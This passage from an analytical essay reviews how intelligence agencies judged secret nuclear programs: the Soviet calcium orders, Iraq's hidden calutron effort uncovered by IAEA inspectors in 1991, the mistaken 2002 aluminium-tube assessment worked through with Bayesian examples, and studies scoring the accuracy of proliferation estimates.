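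That changed once the Soviets could distil calcium themselves. Bitterfeld distilled none between July 1948 and August 1949. The pause could have meant that the program was in trouble, that it had enough calcium or that a Soviet plant had taken over. The analysts chose the last explanation, partly because they had heard rumours of such a plant, and Lowenhaupt still thought they were right decades later. The program was not in trouble, because it made the plutonium for its first bomb during the pause. According to the encyclopedia article *Soviet atomic bomb project*, its first production reactor began operating in mid-1948 and its scientists separated the first plutonium metal in mid-1949.

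## Iraq before 1991: the program that inspectors uncovered

Four decades after the calcium orders at Bitterfeld, purchases again revealed a secret nuclear program. Western analysts noticed Iraqi buyers looking for parts for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by raising its share of uranium-235, and correctly concluded that Iraq wanted a bomb. But they missed Iraq's most advanced effort, which used a different method and needed few suspicious purchases.

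Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, promising not to build nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body, inspected the nuclear material that Iraq declared. Israel believed Iraq would use Osirak, a reactor that French engineers were building at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, to make plutonium, and bombed it in June 1981. Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret.

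Kay (1993), who led three of the later inspections, described how an Iraqi task force debated whether Iraq should first leave the treaty. Saddam Hussein asked Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who became the program's scientific head, whether staying in the treaty would hinder the secret work. Jaffar recalled immediately saying no.

Former inspectors interviewed in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, from the American government laboratory PNNL, recall having access to four locations at Tuwaitha, a site with hundreds of buildings. They came every April and November, so the Iraqis could use even the inspected buildings for other work between visits. An earth bank at least 30 metres high hid much of the site. Finding nothing wrong at those four locations was almost no evidence about the rest of Tuwaitha, let alone the rest of Iraq.

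### What outsiders believed in 1990

By 1989 American intelligence agencies presumed that Iraq wanted to be able to make nuclear explosives, according to FAS's *Early Western Assessments*. Iraq was buying nuclear equipment it had no immediate use for, sometimes through front companies. Analysts were sure that it meant to build a secret centrifuge plant, because it had no nuclear power stations that would need enriched fuel. But they thought Iraq was still at an early stage and unlikely to succeed before 1995 without significant foreign help.

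British intelligence reached much the same conclusion in September 1990. It estimated that Iraq would need at least three years to build a plant and another year to make enough material for one bomb. It also assumed that Iraq was using only centrifuges.

American analysts also considered whether Iraq could make a bomb sooner by using the highly enriched uranium it already had in its reactor fuel, which was under IAEA inspection. A US National Intelligence Estimate said this would take six months to a year, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. This was compatible with the 1995 date, which was for a program that had to enrich its own uranium.

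The IAEA had less to go on. Thorne (1992), who led one of the postwar inspection teams, recalled in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the agency had only press speculation apart from its own inspections. Some of this ignorance was self-imposed. Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors, write in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the agency's directors had a policy of not working with intelligence services. The IAEA could also demand special inspections of undeclared sites, but it had never done so, and there is no record of any treaty member asking it to inspect Iraq this way.

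On 16 January 1991, just before the air war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, the American target list included two nuclear sites. Inspectors eventually found more than twenty, and FAS reports that the inspectors classified sixteen as main facilities.

### The inspections of 1991

In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything it had that could help make nuclear weapons, and gave the IAEA the right to look anywhere. Iraq's first declaration denied having any material usable in weapons, although the IAEA had been inspecting its reactor fuel for years.

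The first team arrived in mid-May and found Tuwaitha in ruins. After the bombing, the Iraqis had stripped the buildings, wrecked some of them further and scattered rubble from elsewhere to hide the evidence. The team also visited Tarmiya, a large complex north of Baghdad where Iraq said it made transformers. Its electricity supply was far too big for that, but the inspectors reported that it was a chemical plant with no nuclear purpose.

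The inspectors had taken plenty of photographs. In Vienna, a veteran of the American wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge sorted them into two piles, one for each of two stages of enrichment, and said they showed the typical Oak Ridge layout.

At about the same time, an Iraqi engineer fled the country and described a huge project based on electromagnetic separation. This method uses large magnets in machines called calutrons, which the United States built during the Second World War and later abandoned. Reconnaissance photographs also showed that the Iraqis had dug up large discs near Tuwaitha and taken them away as soon as the first team left.

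The second team spent late June trying to find the discs, which were magnet parts for calutrons. Iraqi guards kept the team out of one military camp for three days, and the camp was empty when they finally let it in. On 28 June the inspectors arrived unannounced at another camp, near Fallujah. The guards refused to open the gate, but members of the team climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Others drove around the camp and photographed the convoy, and Iraqi security men shot at them.

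On 7 July, under threat of tighter sanctions, Iraq declared three enrichment programs, using calutrons, centrifuges and a chemical process. It also admitted having nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

Iraq still denied trying to design a weapon. In September a team of 45 found the program's records in Baghdad, some of them across the street from hotels that inspectors had been using for months. Iraqi forces held the team in a parking lot for four days before agreeing to let it copy the documents. One of them, a progress report, described work on the bomb itself, and Iraq acknowledged that work in October.

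The crash program came to light only after another defection, in 1995. According to ISIS's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, Iraq started it after invading Kuwait in August 1990, intending to make a weapon from reactor fuel that was under IAEA inspection. The Iraqis planned to take the fuel just after the IAEA's routine visit in November 1990 and have the metal for a bomb ready by April 1991. Inspectors could establish that November where the fuel was, but not what Iraq planned to do with it the following month.

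### How large, and how close to a bomb

Davis and Kay estimated that the program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost $5 billion to $10 billion over ten years. In 1993 Kay put the cost at $7 billion to $12 billion. The number of sites depends on what one includes. Thorne's January 1992 map lists 19, while NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Facilities* counts 10 major installations and more than 20 factories that made equipment or materials for them.

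Estimates of how long Iraq needed vary more, partly because they are for different routes.

| Estimate or plan | Route | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Western assessments, early 1990 | Centrifuges | Unlikely before 1995 without foreign help |
| British intelligence, September 1990 | Centrifuges only | At least four years to the material for one bomb |
| US National Intelligence Estimate | Existing reactor fuel | Six months to a year |
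| Iraq's own crash plan | Existing reactor fuel | Metal ready by April 1991 |
| Davis and Kay, 1992 | Mainly calutrons | 18 to 30 months to the material for one bomb |
| Kay, 1993 | Not specified | A weapon by 1994, if there had been no war |

If the 18 to 30 months run from the start of the war, Iraq would have had its material between mid-1992 and mid-1993. The 1990 estimates therefore put the date about two years too late. That error is smaller than the one about the first Soviet bomb, and much smaller than the one about the number of sites. The American estimate for reactor fuel was close to Iraq's actual plan, although the analysts don't seem to have known about the plan.

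Even 18 months may be too short. When the war began, 8 of the 70 calutrons planned for Tarmiya's main building were running, and Iraq had been installing roughly one a month. At that rate, the other 62 would have taken about five more years. Iraq would have had to install them much faster or get enough material from a half-finished plant. According to the US Persian Gulf War Illness Task Force, Tarmiya is known to have held only about half a kilogram of low-enriched uranium, which can't be used in a bomb. Davis and Kay thought highly of the Iraqi engineers but said they did not know whether all 70 machines would have worked as designed.

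Other sources were more doubtful that Iraq was close to a bomb. *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, found no sign that Iraq would have avoided serious difficulties in moving from a pilot plant to large-scale production. A German engineer named Stemmler called reports that Iraq was a year from a bomb "ridiculous", according to *Does Iraq have the bomb?* in Green Left, a partisan Australian weekly. But his evidence concerned the centrifuge designers of 1988 and 1989, so it has little bearing on calutrons or the plan to use reactor fuel. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge work, took the opposite view. "We were so close to getting a bomb," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq's 'Nuclear Mastermind' Tells Tale of Ambition, Deceit*. He had built a prototype, but his claim also made his own career look more important.

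The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the program was less efficient than its size suggested. The inspectors' recollections support her finding. One spent a long time trying to understand why two Iraqi teams that should have worked together had no contact, until he put them at the same table and saw that they hated each other. Official reports described good progress but left out problems that the people who did the work later described. Kay joked that the program would have gone better if the Iraqis had locked up their physicists, who kept thinking of better ways to do things.

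Before the 1991 war, analysts underestimated the size of Iraq's program. Once they had seen how large it was, they could easily overestimate its progress, because the size of a program's staff, facilities and budget is good evidence of how much a government wants a weapon but weaker evidence of how soon it will have one.

### The clues that existed beforehand

Western governments noticed Iraq's centrifuge purchases. By mid-1988, Iraqi buyers were looking for parts and technology in Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands and France, and trying to hire German experts. Analysts also realised that confidential German centrifuge designs had reached Iraq. One former inspector thinks the IAEA could have learned of Iraq's interest in centrifuges from open sources alone in the late 1980s, if anyone had asked it to look.

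Suppliers apparently saw little risk in the trade. Kay once asked Jaffar who had sold Iraq a strictly controlled steel that centrifuge builders need, and suggested that the seller must have charged extra for the risk. Jaffar showed him the invoice, without the supplier's name, and the price was a few cents a pound above the market rate.

Some clues were in government files. In December 1988, the US Commerce Department approved the sale to an Iraqi ministry of an instrument whose uses included measuring the quality of uranium. UN inspectors later found two American-licensed instruments of this kind in the weapons program, according to the Wisconsin Project. An ordinary laboratory might have wanted one too, so the application alone proved little. It would have meant more to someone who also had the file on centrifuge purchases.

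Other clues were visible but misread. Al-Qaim, near the Syrian border, made fertiliser from phosphate rock, which contains a little uranium. A British defence minister told Parliament in December 1990 that workers there could extract only "minute quantities" (Hansard, 1990). The rock does contain very little uranium, but a plant that processes a great deal of it can collect a useful amount. Thorne lists Al-Qaim among the sites that produced or processed Iraq's undeclared uranium. Furat, where Iraq planned to make centrifuges, was not hit during the war because American planners had mistaken it for a general industrial plant (*Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says*, Los Angeles Times, 1991).

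Tarmiya is the most instructive mistake. Before the war, a low-grade report from a human source named it as a possible nuclear site. Photo interpreters disagreed with the report because they saw no security fence, anti-aircraft guns or power lines. The site went on a secondary target list. Early in the war, a pilot with some leftover rockets happened to hit it. Photographs taken two days later showed five huge cranes, more than a hundred people, and objects like giant frisbees coming out of the wreckage. The Americans didn't know what they were looking at, but they bombed the site thoroughly.

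The site had no fence because the whole surrounding area was closed to the public. Its power came through underground cables because the Iraqis had learned what photo interpreters look for. Kay attributed this knowledge to a spy's leak of American satellite secrets to the Soviet Union and to the satellite intelligence that the United States had shared with Iraq during the Iran-Iraq War.

The missing fence and guns were reasonable evidence against a secret plant, since ordinary factories seldom have them. The missing power lines were not evidence against one, because a complex more than three kilometres across needs electricity whatever it makes. The interpreters had considered only whether a nuclear plant would look like this, not whether an ordinary factory would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of ordinary factories this size show no power supply in photographs, perhaps because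 they are unfinished. Suppose also that a quarter of secret plants have buried cables, and that 5% of the rest show no supply for other reasons. Then about 29% of secret plants would show no power lines, nearly three times the share of ordinary factories.

The details of this story vary. Kay said in his talk that the underground cable was 25 kilometres long, while he and Davis wrote in their article that it came from a substation "several kilometers away". Kelley (2023) notes that only very high-level summaries of the inspections in Iraq are readily available, so much of the history depends on what the inspectors chose to tell.

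A third group of clues surfaced only after the war. Iraq's state electricity company had ordered the iron for the calutron magnets from a European foundry in unfinished form to avoid suspicion, and Iraqi plants did the final machining. According to ISIS's *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies*, the former Iraqi nuclear scientist Khidhir Hamza said in 1999 that a colleague had used a student's card to copy about 300 technical reports in an American library, including some on magnet design. Copying reports with a student's card would not have looked unusual to the library.

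Between 1967 and 1976, Jaffar published 12 papers on accelerator experiments in Birmingham and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva. The papers ended about five years before Iraq, by its own account, began secret enrichment. Someone who noticed the gap could have inferred that he had changed jobs, but not that he was building calutrons.

### A warning from Geneva

One outsider did suspect calutrons. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) describes a 1979 visit to CERN by an Iraqi engineer, who asked detailed questions about how an unusually large magnet was built. The physicist in charge of the magnet attached no particular importance to the questions. His colleague André Gsponer concluded that a calutron program was the only plausible explanation for them. Gsponer mentioned Iraq in a paper for a 1980 conference on the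 Non-Proliferation Treaty, but couldn't get anyone interested.

Gsponer was right about the method, but "only plausible explanation" was too strong. CERN is open to visitors from everywhere, and Jaffar had worked there, so an Iraqi asking about its best-known speciality was not very strange. The visit was enough to justify monitoring Iraqi interest in large magnets, which would have taken little effort. It also weakens the Iraqi claim that the secret program was a response to the Israeli bombing two years later, though asking about a magnet doesn't show that Iraq had already decided to build a bomb.

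Erkman and colleagues find it hard to believe that a program costing billions could stay hidden, and they argue that Western governments must have known about the calutrons and kept quiet. They quote a retired IAEA official, Jon Jennekens, who complained that the Americans and British had caught people smuggling precision timing devices to Iraq and never told the agency. That shows that governments withheld information about the program, but not that they knew about the calutrons. The target list is strong evidence that they didn't know, because air planners who knew what Tarmiya was would be unlikely to have left it to a pilot with spare rockets.

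### Why analysts missed the calutrons

Analysts considered calutrons obsolete. The Americans had given them up for large-scale enrichment soon after the war because other methods were cheaper, and had made the details public. Nobody expected a country to choose them in the 1980s, so analysts didn't watch for calutron supplies. Thorne objected to the word "obsolete", because computers and magnet technology had improved a great deal in 46 years and Iraq did not much care about cost. Davis and Kay add that independent experts made the same mistake as the intelligence agencies. Some found the project hard to believe even after the inspectors had begun to uncover it.

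Kay called this habit "mirror imaging", meaning that analysts assume others will do a job the way their own country does it now. At Al Atheer, the main weapons design site, an inspector from an American weapons laboratory told him the site couldn't be a bomb facility because it would not meet American workplace safety rules. When other scientists dismissed a test bunker because it had too few instruments, Kay sent them to look at old American test sites.

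The supplies would have been hard to spot anyway. Iraq made most of the calutron equipment itself, and any research laboratory could freely buy the materials and tools required. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities should have attracted attention. Answering that would have taken a survey of ordinary buyers. Lowenhaupt's colleagues made such a survey for calcium, but they had an informant who told them that calcium mattered.

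Another mistake was to treat the lack of detected calutrons as evidence that Iraq had none. According to the Middle East Policy Council, experts thought calutrons were outdated and easy to detect, which would have made their apparent absence seem like good evidence. But it would have been good evidence only if someone had been looking for them. The interpreters who studied Tarmiya were checking for general signs of a secret plant, and one of the most useful, the power supply, was underground.

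Detecting Iraq's centrifuge program may have made analysts less likely to notice the calutrons. They already had an explanation for why Iraq wanted uranium, scientists and secrecy, so further evidence of enrichment would not have suggested a second method. David Albright and Mark Hibbs, who wrote the most detailed early accounts of the program, concluded in 1992 that Western agencies had concentrated on centrifuges and missed the calutrons completely. By 1993 Albright was also criticizing governments for not following up their leads aggressively, writing that they had known enough before the invasion of Kuwait to justify acting.

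So outsiders had not missed Iraq's program entirely. *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards*, a Stanford study, describes it as suspected but "grossly underestimated and misunderstood".

### How the IAEA changed its methods

In 1991 inspectors in Iraq began wiping surfaces with cloths and sending the cloths to laboratories, which looked for particles of uranium and plutonium. Particles found at Tarmiya contradicted Iraq's claim that the site was an electrical factory. The IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002) calls the summer of 1991 a turning point for inspections.

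A government can remove machines in a weekend, as Iraq did, but removing every particle is much harder. Clean samples from a building are therefore better evidence that nobody enriched uranium there than an empty room is. They don't show whether anyone enriched uranium in buildings that the inspectors never enter.

Access was the harder problem, because the IAEA's rights in Iraq came from a cease-fire and no country would accept them voluntarily. In May 1997 the agency's board approved a more modest arrangement, the Model Additional Protocol. A country that adopts it must report all its nuclear activities, from mining to waste, and let inspectors visit suspect sites at short notice, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards*. One veteran of the Iraq inspections worries when newspapers call this "anytime, anywhere" access, because it falls far short of what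 he had there.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the old system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, while the new one has no known major failure. That is encouraging, but Baker counts at most a few known attempts to cheat under the stronger systems, and a successful attempt would be missing from the record because nobody would know about it.

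The IAEA also wrote a guide for its analysts called the Physical Model. It covers the known routes to bomb material, including old ones, so analysts are less likely to overlook a method just because it is outdated. It lists the indicators that each route would produce and grades them by how specific they are. A strong indicator is almost never present without the nuclear activity, a weak one is often present for other reasons, and a medium one falls in between.

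The grades are a rough version of the likelihood ratio. Suppose a strong indicator has a ratio of 100 and a weak one a ratio of 2. The strong indicator raises the probability of the activity from a starting estimate of 5% to 84%, while the weak one raises it to about 10%. Six or seven independent weak indicators would be needed to match the strong one.

An object can also become a stronger indicator as it is manufactured. A finished calutron magnet is a strong indicator, but a rough iron casting, which was all the European foundry saw, is a weak one. An analyst who finds no strong indicators in trade records still has to consider how much the country can make for itself. Analysts can also overrate an ordinary item, as American analysts did with Iraq's aluminium tubes in 2002.

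## Iraq in 2002: aluminium tubes and missing evidence

At the end of 2000, two years after UN inspectors left Iraq, American intelligence agencies still saw no major steps towards rebuilding its nuclear program. They changed their minds mainly because of an order for aluminium tubes. In March 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of 7075-T6, a strong alloy, and they got samples when authorities overseas seized a shipment.

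The CIA decided that the tubes were for gas centrifuges. In a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, most agencies agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and would probably have a weapon within the decade. They called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence", although their confidence in the overall judgment was only "moderate". Officials were less careful in public. Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?* quotes a September 2002 statement that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs".

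In fact, the tubes were almost certainly for artillery rockets. Much of what is known about the mistake comes from *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the 2005 report by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb.

### The case for centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas inside a cylinder, called the rotor, so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. The rotor must be strong, and it works best with thin walls and plenty of room inside. The first CIA analyst to examine the aluminium tubes had worked in the enrichment industry and quickly concluded that they were rotors. According to the political scientist Robert Jervis in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the analyst's superiors sent this conclusion to the president before other agencies had studied the tubes.

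CIA analysts pointed out that the tubes resembled parts of two old centrifuge designs, Beams and Zippe, named after their inventors. Before 1991 Iraq had worked on a Beams machine with aluminium rotors whose walls were more than 3 millimetres thick. The analysts admitted that the designs were dated, but argued that Iraq would build what it could manage without foreign experts. This was reasonable, especially after analysts had missed Iraq's calutrons in 1990 partly because they thought nobody would use such an old method.

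The Energy Department, which employed the government's main centrifuge experts, agreed that the tubes could work but thought them a poor choice. Its Oak Ridge laboratory tested them and found them too narrow to be efficient. Iraq's prototype centrifuge from before the 1991 war, which had carbon-fibre rotors, could do four to five times as much enrichment. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines made from the tubes to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. The department added that Beams had never got his own design past the pilot stage.

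Tests of the tubes' strength didn't settle the matter. A CIA contractor spun one at 60,000 revolutions per minute, which gave only a rough indication of their strength. Further tests in January 2003 seemed to show that the tubes were too weak. The CIA blamed the test equipment, and its contractors issued a correction, which the agency took to mean that the tubes could survive 90,000 revolutions per minute. The Energy Department didn't accept the correction.

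### The case for rockets

The Energy Department thought the tubes were for the Nasser 81, an 81-millimetre artillery rocket that Iraq had copied from the Italian Medusa. In 1996 Iraq had told inspectors which alloy and dimensions it used for these rockets. The tubes it was now trying to buy matched exactly, including the wall thickness.

| Feature | Argument for centrifuges | Argument for rockets |
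|---|---|---|
| Alloy | High strength suggested a rotor | Fourteen other countries used it in rockets |
| Dimensions | Similar to two old centrifuge designs | Identical to Iraq's own rocket tubes |
| Manufacturing tolerances | Tighter than a rocket should need | Looser than in Iraq's earlier centrifuges; inexperienced engineers often over-specify when copying |
| Price | Up to $17.50 each, which seemed high | An American firm quoted $19.27, even without the tight tolerances |
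| Quantity | Over 100,000, enough for a very large plant | No country seeking a bomb had ever run so many centrifuges |
| Secretive buying | Suggested a forbidden purpose | Sanctions also banned buying them for ordinary weapons |

According to ISIS (2003), the CIA inferred from the large number of tubes ordered that Iraq planned a plant with tens of thousands of centrifuges. But a large order for a part poorly suited to centrifuges can also be a sign that the buyer wants it for something else.

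The CIA was confident partly because the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, had told it the tubes were very unlikely to be rocket bodies. The center's two main rocket analysts later said they hadn't known the Nasser 81's dimensions, which the Energy Department had circulated in August 2001. A CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications, but the agency turned this down in early September 2002 on the grounds that it already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. In 1947, by contrast, analysts tracking Soviet calcium orders looked for ordinary customers before deciding what the calcium was for.

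### Why the rocket question mattered more

Much of the argument was about whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge. Jervis points out that people did not clearly separate this from the stronger claim that Iraq had bought them for that purpose. To infer the purpose from the tubes' suitability, an analyst also needs to know how likely Iraq was to order such tubes if it had no centrifuge program.

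Suppose, with invented numbers, that Iraq had a 50% chance of ordering these tubes for rockets, whether or not it had a centrifuge program. If it had a program, suppose there was also an independent 10% chance that it would order them for centrifuges, to which they were poorly suited. The chance of an order is then 50% without a program and 55% with one. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so the order raises the estimated probability of a program from 30% to only 32%.

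Someone who trusted the Army's experts might have put the chance of a rocket order at just 2%, which makes the ratio about 6 and raises the estimate to 72%. An error about the centrifuges would have mattered much less. With the chance of a rocket order back at 50%, raising the chance that centrifuge builders would want the tubes from 10% to 30% moves the final estimate only from 32% to 36%. So the specifications of an Italian rocket would have been more useful than any number of spin tests.

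The rest of the nuclear evidence was thin. Iraq was also trying to buy magnets and balancing machines. A centrifuge plant would need both, but many other factories use them, and sources thought the magnets were probably for missiles. Iraq had also moved some former nuclear scientists back to its atomic energy commission. A report that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger turned out to come from forged documents, one of which referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", although that date was a Friday.

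The Energy Department nevertheless agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, because of this other evidence. The CIA would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. A policymaker who read that most agencies agreed could easily have missed that these two did so for incompatible reasons. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both the tubes as evidence and the conclusion. An Energy Department analyst later told the WMD Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its program.

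### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, judged that Iraq had done no work on nuclear weapons design since 1991. It reported in 2004 that Iraq's effort to make 81-millimetre rockets best explained the tubes, and that it had found no program to develop a centrifuge of that diameter. Jaffar, who had run the enrichment work before 1991, told the investigators that making rotors from the tubes was possible but impractical. Iraq already owned 500 tons of aluminium shafts 120 millimetres across. A wider rotor would have been better for enrichment, but Iraq was using the shafts in its rocket work.

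The rocket explanation did not easily account for the strict standard in Iraq's foreign orders for tubes. Iraq's rocket builders had often used tubes below that standard, and just before the war they were accepting lower-quality ones made in Iraq. The investigators attributed this mismatch to bureaucracy and fear. The rockets scattered too widely, the head of military industry wanted quick results, and engineers tightened the specifications because they had no time to find the cause. The lead engineer also feared that his superiors would hold him responsible for rejected parts. An analyst in Washington could hardly have guessed these reasons, but didn't need to, because the tubes matched Iraq's declared rocket in both alloy and dimensions.

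### When finding nothing counted as evidence

The discoveries of 1991 had badly embarrassed the agencies, and they didn't want to underestimate Iraq again. The WMD Commission found that analysts had begun to treat contradictory information as a sign that Iraq was still hiding weapons. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA and the Army's experts called this a cover story. The CIA acknowledged that it had little information about Iraq's programs, but suggested this was partly because Iraq had succeeded in hiding them.

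The clearest example concerns biological weapons. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball had invented a story about laboratories on trucks, and the CIA was looking for them. In a memo that Jervis quotes, the agency wrote that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden".

Suppose inspectors have a 60% chance of finding a program if one exists, and never report one that doesn't. An analyst begins 80% sure there is a program, and the inspectors find nothing. The chance that a program exists and they missed it is 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. The chance that there is no program is 0.2. The analyst's estimate should therefore fall to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.2), or about 62%.

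The memo is partly right, which may be why the mistake was so tempting. Suppose the analyst's 80% consists of a 40% chance of a badly hidden program, which inspectors are certain to find, and a 40% chance of a well-hidden one, which they have a 20% chance of finding. If a program exists, they therefore have a 60% chance of finding it. When they find nothing, the badly hidden program is ruled out and the probability of a well-hidden one rises from 40% to 62%. The analyst is right that any program must be well hidden, and right to be more confident that a well-hidden one exists, but the probability that there is any program has fallen from 80% to 62%.

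The same example shows why years of searching may add less than one would expect. If a second search had an independent 60% chance of success, finding nothing again would lower the estimate to 39%. If only a well-hidden program could have survived the first search, and the second had a 20% chance of finding it, the estimate would fall only to 56%. An analyst could therefore reasonably have given less weight to repeated failures by the same inspectors using the same methods, but could not reasonably have treated them as evidence for a program.

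In October 2002, before inspectors returned, the Department of Defense's *DoD Briefing on Iraqi Denial and Deception* described the methods Iraq had used against earlier inspections and predicted that it would use them again. That was a good reason to expect less from the new inspections, but it also gave officials a ready explanation if the inspectors found nothing.

The inspectors returned that autumn. They found nothing at a supposed biological weapons site and saw the aluminium tubes being made into rockets, but American and British intelligence didn't reassess their conclusions. This was partly excusable because the inspectors had time to follow up only half the leads that Britain gave them. But even if they had just a 30% chance of finding an existing program, their failure to find one should have lowered an estimate of 80% to 74%. What they saw of the tubes should have changed the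 estimate more, because it was direct evidence that the tubes were for rockets.

### Evidence that nobody collected

Early in 2002 the CIA told its officers around the world to look for information about Iraq's weapons. Jervis notes that the officers were unlikely to ask sources what they had not seen, or to report that a well-placed person knew of no program. He doubts that such reports would have reached analysts even if sent, and the few that did get through seem to have gone no further. Several sources said before the war that Iraq had no such weapons, but officers tended to dismiss this as disinformation. When a Senate committee later asked for the negative evidence, the agencies struggled to produce it because they had no simple way to find it in their files.

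Analysts could have learned from some of the missing evidence. The agencies made a major effort to question Iraqi scientists, including some inside Iraq, and learned of no active program. Some scientists may have lied, or Iraq may have used people the agencies didn't know about, but the estimate should have discussed these possibilities. Jervis also thinks analysts should have asked why they saw so little sign of Iraq buying other centrifuge parts. A plant with tens of thousands of rotors would need bearings and motors for all of them.

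The United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites from 2001 through 2002, and began regularly photographing ammunition depots that it had covered only occasionally before. Analysts didn't know how much the coverage had grown, so they also mistook the extra trucks in the pictures for an increase in activity. This helped persuade them that Iraq was adding to its chemical weapons. They could have avoided the mistake by counting trucks per photograph.

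### How far Iraq's behaviour excuses the analysts

Iraq had hidden a nuclear program before, had obstructed inspectors for years, and was still hiding things. In his October 2003 *Statement on the Interim Progress Report*, David Kay, who was then leading the search, listed documents and equipment in scientists' homes that would have been useful for restarting enrichment. Iraq could have used these leftovers later, so they supported the suspicion of concealment but not the claim that Iraq had restarted its program.

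Saddam Hussein also wanted Iran to think he might have chemical or biological weapons. According to the WMD Commission, he didn't tell his senior commanders that he had none until late 2002, and they were surprised. Perhaps six or seven senior officials had known about his decision to halt the programs. An American spy among Iraq's generals might therefore have sincerely reported that the weapons existed.

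Jervis goes further than most critics in defending the analysts. He believes that even without errors of method they would and should have concluded, though with much less certainty, that Saddam seemed to be pursuing all these weapons. Given Saddam's history, the alternative was hard to believe. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, Thomas Powers objected that the nuclear evidence was sparse, inconclusive, and contradicted on some crucial points.

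Other governments' agreement is a weaker defence than it looks. Israeli intelligence fully shared the American and British view, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Israel's Intelligence Failure & The Iraq War* (2003). But Western services exchanged reports, often without naming the sources, so several services could have been repeating one informant. The British were also more cautious than the Americans about the tubes, noting that they had no definitive intelligence linking the tubes to a nuclear program.

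Political pressure is another possible explanation. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the change between earlier assessments and the 2002 estimate suggests undue influence but doesn't prove it. The commission found no evidence that pressure had changed any judgment, and Jervis largely agrees, since the CIA had reached its conclusion about the tubes in 2001. He suspects that politics mattered more in the last months before the war, when analysts could see the invasion coming and stopped examining the inspectors' results closely.

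Iraq's past is best used to defend the analysts' high starting estimate of the chance that it had secret weapons. It also justifies assuming that inspectors were less likely to succeed. But the analysts then used the same history to interpret the tubes, and counted the result as new evidence. The commission didn't blame them for suspecting Iraq, but it did blame them for going twelve years without producing a single paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons.

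On the nuclear program in particular, the agencies changed their minds mostly because of the tubes, which they could have checked against a rocket that Iraq had declared in 1996. Iraq's history can't explain the change, because the agencies already knew about the hidden program of the 1980s and the obstruction of the 1990s in December 2000, when they still thought Iraq had taken no major steps to rebuild. Iraq then went two more years without inspectors, which was a reason for somewhat more concern.

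## How often secret nuclear programs were judged correctly

American intelligence agencies badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program in 1990, and in 2002 they reported a program that did not exist. Both errors are famous because they were large and had serious consequences, so they are a poor guide to how often agencies get such questions wrong. Several political scientists have tried to measure the error rate by scoring long series of old estimates. Their results seem to contradict each other, mostly because the studies counted different things.

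### Overestimates or underestimates?

Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount's "Misestimation" (2014) studies American failures to predict nuclear weapons programs. An early version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covered 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It found that the United States had overestimated their progress much more often than it had underestimated it or got it right. Koch's *Weapons grade* reports that by 2010 Montgomery had counted nine overestimates among 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. The nine included Libya, North Korea and Iran.

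The 2006 paper tested explanations based on policy, culture, organisations and institutions. It concluded that policy was the main cause, meaning that what a government was already doing about a country distorted what its analysts reported. Montgomery's example was North Korea. American warnings about a secret centrifuge program there grew as relations worsened in the early 2000s, though the warnings may also have hardened policy. In 2010 Montgomery thought the program doubtful, but North Korea's centrifuge plant became public later that year, as the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) notes. The plant makes the 2002 warnings much harder to count as overestimates, though it doesn't prove they were right.

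Alex Bollfrass reached almost the opposite conclusion. He compared Cold War estimates by American, British, and West and East German intelligence, and summarised the results for Good Authority, a political science website. The American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while the German estimates were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

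Montgomery's nine out of 16 is a count of countries, while Bollfrass's percentages are for individual estimates. A country that analysts judged correctly for twenty years and then exaggerated once could count as an overestimate in Montgomery's tally but add mostly correct estimates to Bollfrass's. Montgomery's sample also consists of countries thought to have wanted the bomb, so it can't show how often analysts wrongly suspected countries that didn't. The sample is also small enough that, if the 16 countries were a random sample, the true rate of overestimation could be from about 30% to 80%.

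### What changed after 1958

Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored almost 200 American judgments, made between 1957 and 1966, about whether other countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Close to 80% of the testable ones were right, but the rate rose from 39% in 1957 to 92% in 1960. The percentages in his *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* imply these counts:

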